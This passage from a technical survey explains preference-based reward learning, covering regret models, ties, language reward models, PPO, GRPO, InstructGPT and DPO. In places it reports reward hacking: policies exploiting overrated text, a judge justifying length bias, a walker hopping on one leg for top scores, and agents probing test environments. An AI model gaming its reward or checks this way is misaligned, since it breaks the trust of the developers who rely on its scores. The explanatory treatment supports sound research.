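All of this assumes that a rater's choice depends on the sum of the rewards in each clip, called the partial return. Knox and colleagues argue that people choose on a different basis. For example, if a robot is five steps from its goal and receives a reward of −1 per step, a clip of it taking one step towards the goal and a clip of it taking one step away both have a partial return of −1. The model therefore predicts an even split between the clips, although nearly everyone would pick the step towards the goal.

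They propose that people compare regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If nothing happens by chance,

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the value of a state to a learner that acts optimally from then on. At the start, V* is −5. After the step towards the goal it is −4, so the regret is −5 − (−1 − 4) = 0. After the step away it is −6, and the regret is −5 − (−1 − 6) = 2. Putting negative regret in place of return in the Bradley–Terry formula gives the better clip a probability of 88 percent.

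When two clips start in the same state and both run to the end of a task with no randomness, regret and return give identical predictions. The fit for the three routes is therefore the same under either model. For tasks with randomness, Knox and colleagues define the regret of a step as V*(s) − Q*(s, a), the expected loss from choosing action a in state s. This value doesn't depend on luck, so buying a lottery ticket can be a bad decision even if the ticket wins. They also prove a guarantee that the return model lacks: unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, even if the raters never err or episodes vary in length.

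To see which model describes people better, researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and paid 1 or 2 for each stretch of road. Participants first learned these values as sums of money and drove the van themselves. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. They then measured each model's loss on answers they had not used to set its scale. The last column below converts this loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to participants' actual answers.

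| Model | Loss per answer | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicts people's preferences better than the return model, but neither does much better than chance. Some of the pairs may have been close calls, and people surely also responded to things that neither formula contains. When the researchers split the answers into training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The return model had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help it. Without that batch, it produced policies worse than random driving.

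The regret model also requires a lot of computation. V* depends on the reward function, which changes with every training update, so the algorithm has to keep estimating optimal behaviour under the latest reward function. Knox and colleagues made this practical by preparing a set of policies in advance and using them to approximate V*. Contrastive preference learning avoids the problem by fitting a policy directly to the comparisons.

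Critics also question the psychology. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model requires raters to know, or at least estimate, how much worse each action is than the best one. It proposes a middle position in which raters only need a sense of what the policy they are watching is likely to do next. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) says the return model is rarely accurate for clips, but concedes that regret does not describe every human preference either. The evidence so far supports the fairly modest conclusion that people consider where a clip starts and where it is heading, and that a model that ignores both will misinterpret some of their answers.

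*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* has its simulated rater compare whole trajectories instead of short clips, because labels based on a short clip's return do not match human judgement.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried instead to make people's answers fit the formula. In one experiment, with about 40 participants in each group, they showed each clip's return or regret beside it, and the answers moved towards whichever quantity was shown. A real project doesn't have these numbers to show, so in a second experiment they taught groups of ten people to work out one of the two quantities themselves. The answers again moved in the intended direction.

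Better conformity did not always produce a better reward function. Answers from people trained on regret led to near-optimal policies more often than answers from an untrained group, while answers from people trained on return did comparatively poorly. But regret training did not carry over when participants learned it with the van and then judged a spaceship game with different rewards, whereas return training did. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating than the return group. Training raters on regret is therefore promising when they will keep judging the same task, but hard to recommend as general preparation. Rewording the question alone helped in some settings and had no clear effect in others.

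The dispute matters less when raters judge complete answers from a language model, because most systems treat a whole answer as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between preference models then largely disappear. The differences reappear when raters judge unfinished reasoning. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge such a fragment partly by how they expect it to continue, and that adding up the rewards so far leaves this out.

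### Ties, strength and ratings

Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip by setting μ to 0.5, which pulls the two sums together. A more careful treatment gives ties a probability of their own. The Rao–Kupper model of 1967 adds a parameter θ of at least 1:

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + θ exp(R₂))

The formula for the second clip swaps R₁ and R₂, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. A clip's R must exceed the other's by ln θ for the clip to have an even chance of winning outright. When θ = 1, the probability of a tie is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

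Davidson's model of 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, this preserves a property that the Rao–Kupper model loses, which is that the odds between two outright wins depend only on the two options' merits. If B beats A by ln 4, those odds should be 4 to 1:

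| Model | B preferred | Tie | A preferred | Odds of B against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 80% | – | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 2 | 67% | 22% | 11% | 6 to 1 |
| Davidson, tie parameter 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% | 4 to 1 |

*Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends Davidson's version to choices among several options.

An interface without a tie button also distorts the fit. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume that people follow the Rao–Kupper model and choose at random when forced to pick between options they consider equal. In the example with θ = 2, half of the ties go to B, which raises its share to 78 percent. A Bradley–Terry fit then gives a difference of ln 3.5, or 1.25, instead of the true 1.39. Counting each tie as half a vote has the same effect. The bias always shrinks the difference but never reverses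 it, so the better option in each pair still gets the higher estimated reward. With this θ the estimated difference is about a tenth too small, which seems tolerable, but the bias grows when ties are more common. Liu and colleagues report better language models after including ties in training, but other language models supplied those ties because datasets with human-labelled ties are scarce.

Many interfaces for comparing language model answers also let raters record how much better the preferred answer is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes three ways in which developers have used this rating in the Bradley–Terry loss. Meta's Llama 2 project required a larger gap in reward for stronger preferences. The HelpSteer2 project multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the strength of the preference. Others replace the label with a target probability, such as 0.95 for a strong preference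 and 0.65 for a slight one. The paper objects that developers pick all these numbers by hand and that none of the methods explains how a rater decides between "slightly better" and "much better". It favors using ordinal regression, which places cut-off points along the scale of reward differences and learns their positions from the data. The Rao–Kupper model is the simplest case, with one cut-off on each side of zero and ties between them.

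Numeric ratings need no model of choice. If the rater gives a clip the score y, the algorithm can minimise the squared error (R − y)². Suppose the owner gives routes A, B and C scores of 3, 6 and 2 out of 10. With a constant added to every return, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3.5 fit her scores exactly. If her neighbour has the same tastes but spreads his scores half as widely, both of his weights are half as large. Pooling scores from different people therefore mixes differences in taste with differences in how they use the scale.

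Christiano and colleagues tested squared error under favourable conditions, with a program that reported the exact total reward of each clip. On simulated robots, learning from comparisons still worked much better, probably because the totals varied so widely that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. The test did not use human ratings, but these should, if anything, do worse than exact totals, since the same researchers found that people gave consistent comparisons more easily than consistent scores.

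### Averaging several reward models

A network trained on a few hundred comparisons can overfit them. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble, usually of three networks, each on its own random sample drawn with replacement. They held back about 37 percent of the data from each network and adjusted the regularisation until the network's loss on that data was between 1.1 and 1.5 times its training loss.

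Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards or, in practice, their scale, so the networks can rank every pair the same way and still output very different numbers. If one network's rewards range over 100 points and the others' over 1, a plain average mostly reflects the first network. The outputs therefore need a common scale before they are averaged.

Agreement between the networks doesn't rule out an error. Networks with the same design and mostly the same data will share many mistakes, and if every rater missed the same fault, all three networks will confidently reward it.

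### Reward models for language

For a language model, the clip becomes an answer y to a prompt x, and the reward model is itself a language model with a different output. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the standard construction. The developer starts from a model that has already had supervised training on good answers and adds a linear layer on top of its final layer, which outputs a single number. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually read this number at the last token of the answer, a token being a word or piece of a word, because by then the network has processed the whole text. The loss for a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ has the same form as before:

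loss = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If the preferred answer scores 2.1 and the rejected one 0.7, the model assigns an 80 percent probability to the rater's choice. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 3 on a coding question therefore need not indicate a better answer than a score of 1 on a request for a poem, and a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring answers across all prompts could be filtering by topic.

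Reward models can be small. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) used this loss to train ones built on language models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, which judge how well a tutor responds to a pupil's error. Developers test reward models on benchmarks of labelled answer pairs.

When raters rank several answers, the developer can split the ranking into pairs and add up the pairwise losses. The alternative is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater first picks the best answer from the whole set, then the best of the rest, and so on. Each option's chance of being picked is proportional to exp(R), as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the fitted room, exp(R) for routes B, A and C stands in the ratio 36 to 9 to 4. The probability of the ranking B, A, C is therefore

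36/49 × 9/13 ≈ 0.51

The loss is minus the logarithm of this number. Splitting the ranking into three pairs gives 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.69, or about 0.50, which is nearly the same in this example. But the pairwise version counts the rater's two choices as three separate judgements. This overcounting grows with longer rankings, and one careless rater can then have a large effect on the loss.

A single score also doesn't show how uncertain a rating is. An answer that is certainly mediocre can get the same middling score as one that is either excellent or wrong. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and uses it to give a probability to each possible rating. The mediocre answer would then have most of its probability on the middle ratings, while the other answer would have most of its probability split between the highest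 and lowest ratings.

Generative reward models work like the AI labellers that choose between two answers, but they write out their reasoning before judging. For a maths problem, the model can redo the calculation first, whereas a scalar model can't write out its working. Repeating the judgement gives an estimate of the probability that the model favours an answer. If six of eight runs favour the first answer, the estimate is 75 percent, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.10. Running half of the judgements with the answers in the opposite order helps to cancel any bias towards whichever comes first. The prompt can also contain a list of criteria, known as a rubric.

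A model trained on both images and text can also supply the comparisons for training a reward model. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which such a model compares images of a robot's behavior.

A generative judge can work without any further training, but developers can also train it on human comparisons by rewarding it whenever its verdict matches the rater's. It takes far more computation to run than a scalar model, since it may write hundreds of words for each judgement, and reinforcement learning needs a very large number of judgements. Its written reasoning may not show how it reached the verdict, because this training rewards only the verdict itself. A judge that picks the longer answer and then writes a plausible justification earns full reward whenever the rater also preferred the longer answer.

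## Training a policy on the learned reward

An engineer can train the policy on the fitted reward function using any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. But the function is only reliable for the kind of behaviour that people have compared, and the policy develops new behaviour as it improves. Engineers therefore often repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons, fitting the reward and training the policy.

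### The loop of 2017

Christiano and colleagues ran all three steps at the same time. One process ran the policy in its environment and used reinforcement learning to increase its predicted reward. Another took clips of the policy's behaviour and sent pairs of them to a person to compare, choosing pairs on which an ensemble of reward networks disagreed. A third refitted the networks to the person's answers. The policy then trained on the updated rewards, and its new behaviour supplied more clips.

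The first comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random. They made up a quarter of the labels for the simulated robots and 500 of the 5,500 labels for each Atari game. People then labelled at a falling rate, which halved for the robots over the first two million time steps. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward early and saved some labels for behaviour it learned later. For Atari, the networks trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that comparisons of early play did not outweigh newer ones.

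Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Before comparing clips, they read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and, for Atari, played the game for five minutes. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. The researchers blacked out the score on the Atari screen so that the networks could not learn to read it.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
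|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Clear learning in most games, but often below training on the true reward |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in the driving game Enduro | About 1,300 | Level for much of each episode, but confused by changes of background |

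The first two rows are tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the learner and used only to measure its performance. The other three tasks had no known reward function, so they are closer to the method's intended use.

Learned rewards sometimes worked better than the true ones. Robots trained on a reward learned from 1,400 simulated rater labels did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also high for behaviour that usually comes just before success. In the ordinary version of Enduro, players score by passing cars, which a learner exploring at random rarely does. Human raters favoured any progress towards passing, and the policy trained on their answers beat one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score. In Q\*bert, however, the policy trained on human labels never finished the first level, possibly because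 short clips of that game are hard to judge.

Each result with human labels comes from a single run, and the researchers themselves labelled two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours. The evidence on the cost of labelling is more convincing. People judged less than 1 percent of what the learner did, and 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

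### When all the labels come first

Collecting every comparison before training starts would be simpler, but it worked badly when Christiano and colleagues tried it with a simulated rater. In Pong, where each player tries to knock a ball past the other's paddle, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

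They explain this by the way the policy's behaviour changes during training. Early clips show only early behaviour, so the reward network learns only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player constantly misses the ball and seldom scores, so its clips presumably contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but little that scoring is good. More labels of the same early play would hardly help. The rater has to see the long rallies and compare them with rallies that end in a point.

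### When the reward keeps changing

Refitting the reward model during training creates a different problem, because the policy's objective changes with each refit. How much this matters depends on the algorithm. An on-policy algorithm learns from the current policy's latest experience and then discards it. An off-policy algorithm stores its experience in a replay buffer and learns from each step many times. This requires far less interaction with the environment, but each step is stored with the reward that the model gave it at the time.

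Suppose the robot in the room example starts with the fitted weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, which give route A a return of −5. Further comparisons raise w₂ to 1.5, and the return of route A falls to −7. Route B has a return of −6 under both sets of weights, so the robot should switch to B. But if three quarters of the stored trips along A still have the old rewards, the average return for A is −5.5, and the robot will keep driving over the rug.

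Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms partly for this reason. They also gave the robot policies a small bonus for acting randomly, because a policy that explores too little may not find a different behaviour that now earns more reward.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made off-policy learning work by relabelling. Whenever the reward model changes, the algorithm recalculates the reward of every step in the buffer. In the room, all the stored trips along A would then be worth −7, without the robot having to drive them again or the owner having to answer more questions.

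PEBBLE also changes how training begins. Two clips of a robot twitching at random are hard to compare, so the robot first spends 10,000 steps exploring without any human input. During this phase, its reward is

r = ln(distance from the current state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far)

The robot gets more reward for reaching unfamiliar states. If it had only driven around near the door, for example, it would get more reward by heading for the far corner. This exploration makes its behaviour more varied and coherent, so the rater has better material to compare when she starts work.

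With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched the same off-policy algorithm trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. An updated version of the 2017 method, which used the on-policy algorithm PPO, fell short of PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100 comparisons. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six robot-arm tasks, with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons. Tests that removed parts of the method on a four-legged walking task showed that relabelling greatly improved performance and exploration improved it further.

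A program that never made mistakes supplied the comparisons in all of these tests. A person would need more than 55 hours to make 50,000 comparisons at four seconds each, and the B-Pref tests showed how badly such algorithms can do when the rater makes mistakes. Lee and colleagues taught some behaviours by making the comparisons themselves. They needed 50 for a backflip, against 900 in 2017, though nobody compared the two under the same conditions. They used 200 to make a four-legged robot wave a leg, and another 200 to teach a two-legged walker to use both legs. When trained on the benchmark's own reward, the walker had hopped on one leg and still received top scores.

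### Rewards and penalties for a language model

A language model's policy gives a probability to each possible next token. Developers usually start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it on good answers written by people. They then fit a reward model to comparisons of its answers. In the last stage, the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

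If the score were all that mattered, the policy could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, which is a form of overoptimisation. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used one to keep the policy close to the original language model. The policy is trained to maximise the average, over prompts x and its own answers y, of

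r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability of that answer under the reference policy, normally the model before reinforcement learning. β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer scores 2.0 with a log-probability ratio of 5, so the policy is about 148 times (e⁵) as likely as the reference to write it. Its penalised reward is 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. Another answer with a score of 1.8 and a log-probability ratio of 1 has a higher penalised reward, 1.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7, despite its lower score.

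The log ratio can be negative for a single answer, which then receives a small bonus. Its average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. An answer's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so a value of 5 can come from one very unexpected token or from 100 tokens that each contribute 0.05.

Developers can fix β in advance or adjust it during training to hold the divergence at a chosen level. The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, since doubling every score weakens the penalty as much as halving β does. The objective has an exact solution, which some methods use to train a policy without a separate reward model.

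### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT showed that this procedure could turn a general text predictor into a useful assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started from GPT-3, which often continued a prompt without following its instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and used three sets of prompts, mostly from OpenAI's customers.

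| Stage | Prompts | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | About 13,000 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,000 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Nothing |

The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because training larger reward models could be unstable. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples. Training on all the pairs from each prompt together solved this. The researchers also shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. They could do this because comparisons depend only on the differences between scores.

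Most of the comparisons used answers from the supervised models, and only some used answers from models already trained with reinforcement learning. This resembles the setup that failed in Pong, but it is less risky here because the policy starts out competent and the KL penalty keeps its answers close to the kind that people compared.

Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. This fell to 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text, 21 percent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 percent of GPT-3's.

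Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the improvement over GPT-3, since supervised training on the written answers had already produced some of it. Contractors did prefer the final models to the supervised ones. Contractors who had supplied no training data had much the same preferences, so the models had not just learned the original group's tastes. Still, Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

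The training also made the models worse at some standard language tasks, such as translation from French. Mixing in more of GPT-3's original text-prediction training greatly reduced this decline, and contractors liked the answers just as much.

### Better than expected: PPO and GRPO

A score of 1.0 is good news on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.5, and bad news where it usually gets 2.0. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better an answer did than expected. InstructGPT's algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network called a critic to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a variant of PPO, has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group:

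advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

For example, suppose four answers to one prompt score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.61. For PPO, suppose the critic predicted 1.4.

| Score | Advantage in PPO | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | +0.6 | +1.63 |
| 1.0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.82 |
| 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.82 |

PPO makes the second answer less likely because its reward was below the critic's prediction, while GRPO leaves it alone because its reward was average. The table simplifies PPO. The critic makes a new prediction at every token, so different parts of an answer can have different advantages, whereas GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

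GRPO saves a lot of memory by leaving out the critic, which is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024), but it needs more answers per prompt. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes one of NVIDIA's open models, reports using 16, and *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reports 32.

A reward model fitted to comparisons can add an arbitrary constant to all its scores for a prompt. GRPO removes this constant by subtracting the group mean, whereas a critic would have to learn it for each kind of prompt. But GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify noise. If four answers score 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01, the last gets an advantage of 1.73, exactly as it would if the scores were 0, 0, 0 and 1. If all four scores are equal, the policy learns nothing from the group. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches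 Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs that subtract the mean but skip the division.

Both algorithms also limit how much the policy gains from a single large update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) does this by clipping the ratio between an action's new probability and its probability under the policy that produced it. With a limit of 0.2, the algorithm gains nothing from making a good token more than 1.2 times as likely in one round. The policy can still change a lot over many small rounds, so developers add the KL penalty, which measures the policy's distance from a fixed reference.

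### What preference rewards are for now

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer against a known solution or run the code on a set of tests. Using the result as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes its objective in the same form as the objective above, with a score of 0 or 1 from the checker in place of r. Most of the training method is therefore the same, but people don't have to compare outputs.

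Developers also hope that a checker is harder to exploit. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the *DeepSeek-R1* report gives this as a reason for scoring accuracy and format with rules instead of a neural reward model. But checkers have weaknesses too. The Nemotron 3.5 Super runs included a penalty for trying to reach the system behind the test environment.

In recent reports from developers, preference rewards play a smaller part in training and usually come late. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a main stage of verifiable rewards across many tasks, then a stage for software engineering, then RLHF to make the model more robust and improve how it follows instructions and interacts with users. GLM-5 was trained in a similar order. Its training in mathematics, science and code uses right-or-wrong rewards, some of them from judge models. A later stage covers writing,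 translation, role-play and conversational style, and combines fixed rules with two kinds of reward model. A reward model need not be trained on human comparisons, so GLM-5 is weaker evidence than Nemotron that developers still rely on people's preferences.

The preference stage has changed since InstructGPT. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a generative reward model scores the answers. Its training data include synthetic safety examples and human preferences from two public datasets. During reinforcement learning, it compares every pair of answers to a prompt, which would mean 120 comparisons for a group of 16. *Nemotron 3 Nano* justifies using a generative model by citing evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and are less prone to reward hacking.

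The KL penalty is no longer universal either. GLM-5's developers removed it from the reasoning stage to speed up improvement, and the Nemotron 3.5 Super runs did not use one. Omitting the penalty is easier to justify with a checker than with a reward model, since a correct proof is still correct when it is very different from the reference policy's answers.

The boundary between the two kinds of reward is blurry. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) includes chat and safety in the same verifiable-reward stage as mathematics and code. For open-ended tasks, developers can also have a language model score answers against a rubric, though *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the reward then depends heavily on the judge's quality.

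Preference rewards may also be useful for more than open-ended conversation, which *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes as the main use of RLHF today. The paper's experiments varied the prompts and the reward source separately, because earlier comparisons had changed both at once. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved performance in mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics problems with a checker.

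## Learning a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model

A reward model is only a means to a policy, so an algorithm could skip it and learn how to behave directly from comparisons. Wirth and colleagues distinguish three things an algorithm can learn from comparisons: a policy, a preference model that predicts which of two actions a person would prefer in a given state, or a utility function that gives each behaviour a number. In the room example, the policy is "take route B", the preference model contains "B over A", and the utility function contains returns such as −6 and −7. The reward models described so far are utility functions. Getting a policy from a preference model or a utility function takes a further step.

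### Early methods

The simplest way to learn a policy directly is to have a person compare trajectories from pairs of candidate policies. The algorithm ranks the policies by how often their trajectories are preferred, and an evolutionary search uses the ranking to create new candidates. Wirth and colleagues point out that this takes many comparisons, because earlier answers can't be used to judge a new pair of policies.

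*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) introduced a way to reuse an expert's earlier answers when searching for new policies. The robot shows the expert one policy at a time, and the expert ranks it against the earlier ones. The algorithm groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each policy by the share of time it spends in each cluster. It then weights the clusters so that the policies' scores reproduce the expert's ranking. To choose the next policy to show, it searches for one with a high score, adding a bonus for policies unlike the earlier ones.

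Over eight time steps in the room, for example, route A spends 25 percent of the time on the rug, 25 percent on bare floor and 50 percent parked at the goal. Route B spends 75 percent on bare floor and 25 percent parked, and route C spends all its time on bare floor. If the owner ranks them B, A, C, weights of −12 for the rug, 0 for bare floor and 8 for being parked match that ranking, with scores of 2 for B, 1 for A and 0 for C.

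In a simulated maze, the robot reached its target after showing the expert 39 policies on average. It needed 140 when the expert judged every candidate. A program simulated the expert, so the experiment does not show how well a person could rank 39 robot runs. Because the method gives policies numerical scores, Wirth and colleagues class it as learning a utility function, even though the paper's title describes it as policy learning.

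In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues learned preferences between actions. Starting from a sampled state, their algorithm tries each available action and then follows the current policy for the rest of the trajectory, a procedure called a roll-out. It repeats this several times and compares the results. If one action does significantly better than another, the algorithm records a preference for it. It then trains a classifier for each pair of actions, and the new policy chooses the action that wins the classifiers' vote in each state. The algorithm repeats the whole process with the new policy.

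An older version of this procedure used a state only if one action clearly beat all the others. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart with nine possible actions, 27 percent of the states met this condition, whereas 78 percent gave at least one clear preference between two actions.

Fürnkranz and colleagues also applied the method to a simulation of cancer treatment, in which earlier researchers had set the reward for a patient's death at −60. Instead of using such a number, their version ranked survival above death and, between two surviving patients, favoured the treatment that was at least as good on both tumour size and toxicity. If each treatment was better on one measure, it recorded no preference. The learned policy led to fewer simulated deaths than any fixed dose or random dosing. However, comparing four doses in one state took 60 pairs of roll-outs, which is easy for a program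 but hardly feasible for a doctor. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen state.

### Deriving direct preference optimisation

In his 2024 talk *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour grouped Fürnkranz's method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers use for language models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), derived DPO from the KL-penalised objective, the average of r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers.

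The first step is to maximise this exactly. The best policy is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers y, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, substitute r = β ln(π\*/π_ref) + β ln Z(x) into the objective. It becomes β ln Z(x) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π\*. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π\*.

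Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and β is 0.1. Z is then about 2.79:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy's probability | β ln(π\*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.18 | −0.10 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

A real prompt has too many possible answers to calculate Z, so the formula is of little use for finding the policy from the reward. The second step is to use it in reverse, to find the reward from the policy. The last column of the table gives the rewards calculated this way from the two sets of probabilities, apart from a constant of about 0.10, which is β ln Z.

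The third step is to put this expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model. The model only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so β ln Z cancels. With a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β ln(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)))

Every term is now a probability that a language model can compute. The developer lowers this loss with ordinary supervised training, without fitting a separate reward model or sampling new answers.

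For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the log ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7 times as likely as the reference to write the preferred answer and a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the model's probability for the rater's choice is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is −ln 0.62 = 0.47.

Training on this pair raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight of β × (1 − 0.62), or 0.038. If the log ratios were swapped, the weight would be 0.062, so pairs that the policy gets wrong have more influence on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

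They also prove that DPO does not limit which reward functions can be expressed, because any reward function is equivalent, up to a constant for each prompt, to β times the log ratio between some policy and the reference. This is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". In Wirth and colleagues' terms, DPO learns a policy and a utility function at the same time, with one network for both.

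### The first tests against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, the model continued film reviews and a classifier scored how positive the text was, so the true reward was known. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the true reward. They say both algorithms optimise the same objective, so the gap suggests that PPO had not reached the optimum, and better PPO training might narrow it.

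The second task was summarising forum posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO's. When people compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they chose DPO's 58 percent of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had been trained on, DPO won 36 percent of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26 percent.

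The third task, dialogue, gives less evidence about PPO. The only PPO model tested was a public one that never beat the base model, so the researchers instead compared DPO with a method that generates 128 answers to each prompt and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well or better, with much less computation per answer.

### Near-certain preferences

In two-stage training, regularisation keeps the reward model's scores finite even when raters are unanimous, and the KL penalty then limits how much the policy can change to raise those scores. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives this as one reason DPO can drift towards always giving the same answer.

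Identity preference optimisation (IPO) changes the objective to avoid this. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as the usual KL-penalised objective with a different reward, namely the probability that a rater prefers the answer to one from the reference model. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even a unanimous preference has a limited effect. If τ is the weight on the KL penalty, the resulting loss is

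loss = (ln(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) − 1/(2τ))²

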